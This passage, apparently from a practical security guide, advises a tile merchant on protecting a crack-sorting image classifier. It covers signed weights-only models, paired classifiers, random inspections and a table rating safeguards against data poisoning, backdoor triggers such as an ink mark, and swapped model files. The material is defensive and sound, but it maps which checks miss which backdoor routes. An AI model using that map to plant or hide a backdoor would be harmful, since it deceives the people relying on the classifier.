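The duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Software that sorts cracked tiles for a builders' merchant is unlikely to count as high-risk.

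### What should the merchant do?

The merchant can start by choosing a pre-trained model from a publisher that signs its files. The engineer should download it in a format that holds only weights and check the signature against an identity found on the publisher's own website. The engineer should also record the model's version and hash, and which maker supplied each photographed tile. Two employees can label the photographs independently. These steps cost little, but they would not stop a backdoor in a file the publisher had signed.

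To guard against that, the merchant could fine-tune a second classifier from an unrelated publisher's model and have staff inspect every tile on which the two disagree. An ink mark that activates a backdoor in one model would probably do nothing in the other. If each classifier is 97% accurate and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about

2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 5.8%

of ordinary tiles, or 58 in every 1,000. In practice they would probably make many of the same mistakes on difficult tiles and disagree less often. The comparison is less useful against poisoned photographs, because both classifiers would train on them.

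Random inspections can catch some of the faults that the classifiers miss. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 tiles that the classifiers pass are cracked. If the staff inspect 50 of the 1,000 at random, they have about an 88% chance of finding at least one cracked tile. Finding one wouldn't prove an attack, but a maker whose cracked tiles kept passing would be worth investigating.

In the table, "stops" means that the safeguard blocks the attack if everyone uses it correctly, and "reduces" means that it makes the attack less likely to succeed, easier to discover or less harmful.

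| Safeguard | Data poisoning that lowers overall accuracy | Data poisoning that is targeted or plants a backdoor | Signed model swapped for a backdoored one | Backdoor present before signing | Malicious code in the weights file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Reduces | Reduces | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Dataset hashes | Reduces | Reduces | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
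| Differential privacy | Reduces | Reduces | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Splitting the data and voting | Reduces | Reduces | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Accuracy test on clean inputs | Reduces | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Signature on all the model's files | Does nothing | Does nothing | Stops | Does nothing | Reduces |
| Weights-only file format | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Stops |
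| Backdoor scan | Does nothing | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Does nothing |
| Second classifier from an unrelated model | Does nothing | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Does nothing |
| AI bill of materials | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Isolated computer and random inspections | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |

A signature only reduces the risk of malicious code because it blocks code that an outsider adds later, but not code from the publisher.
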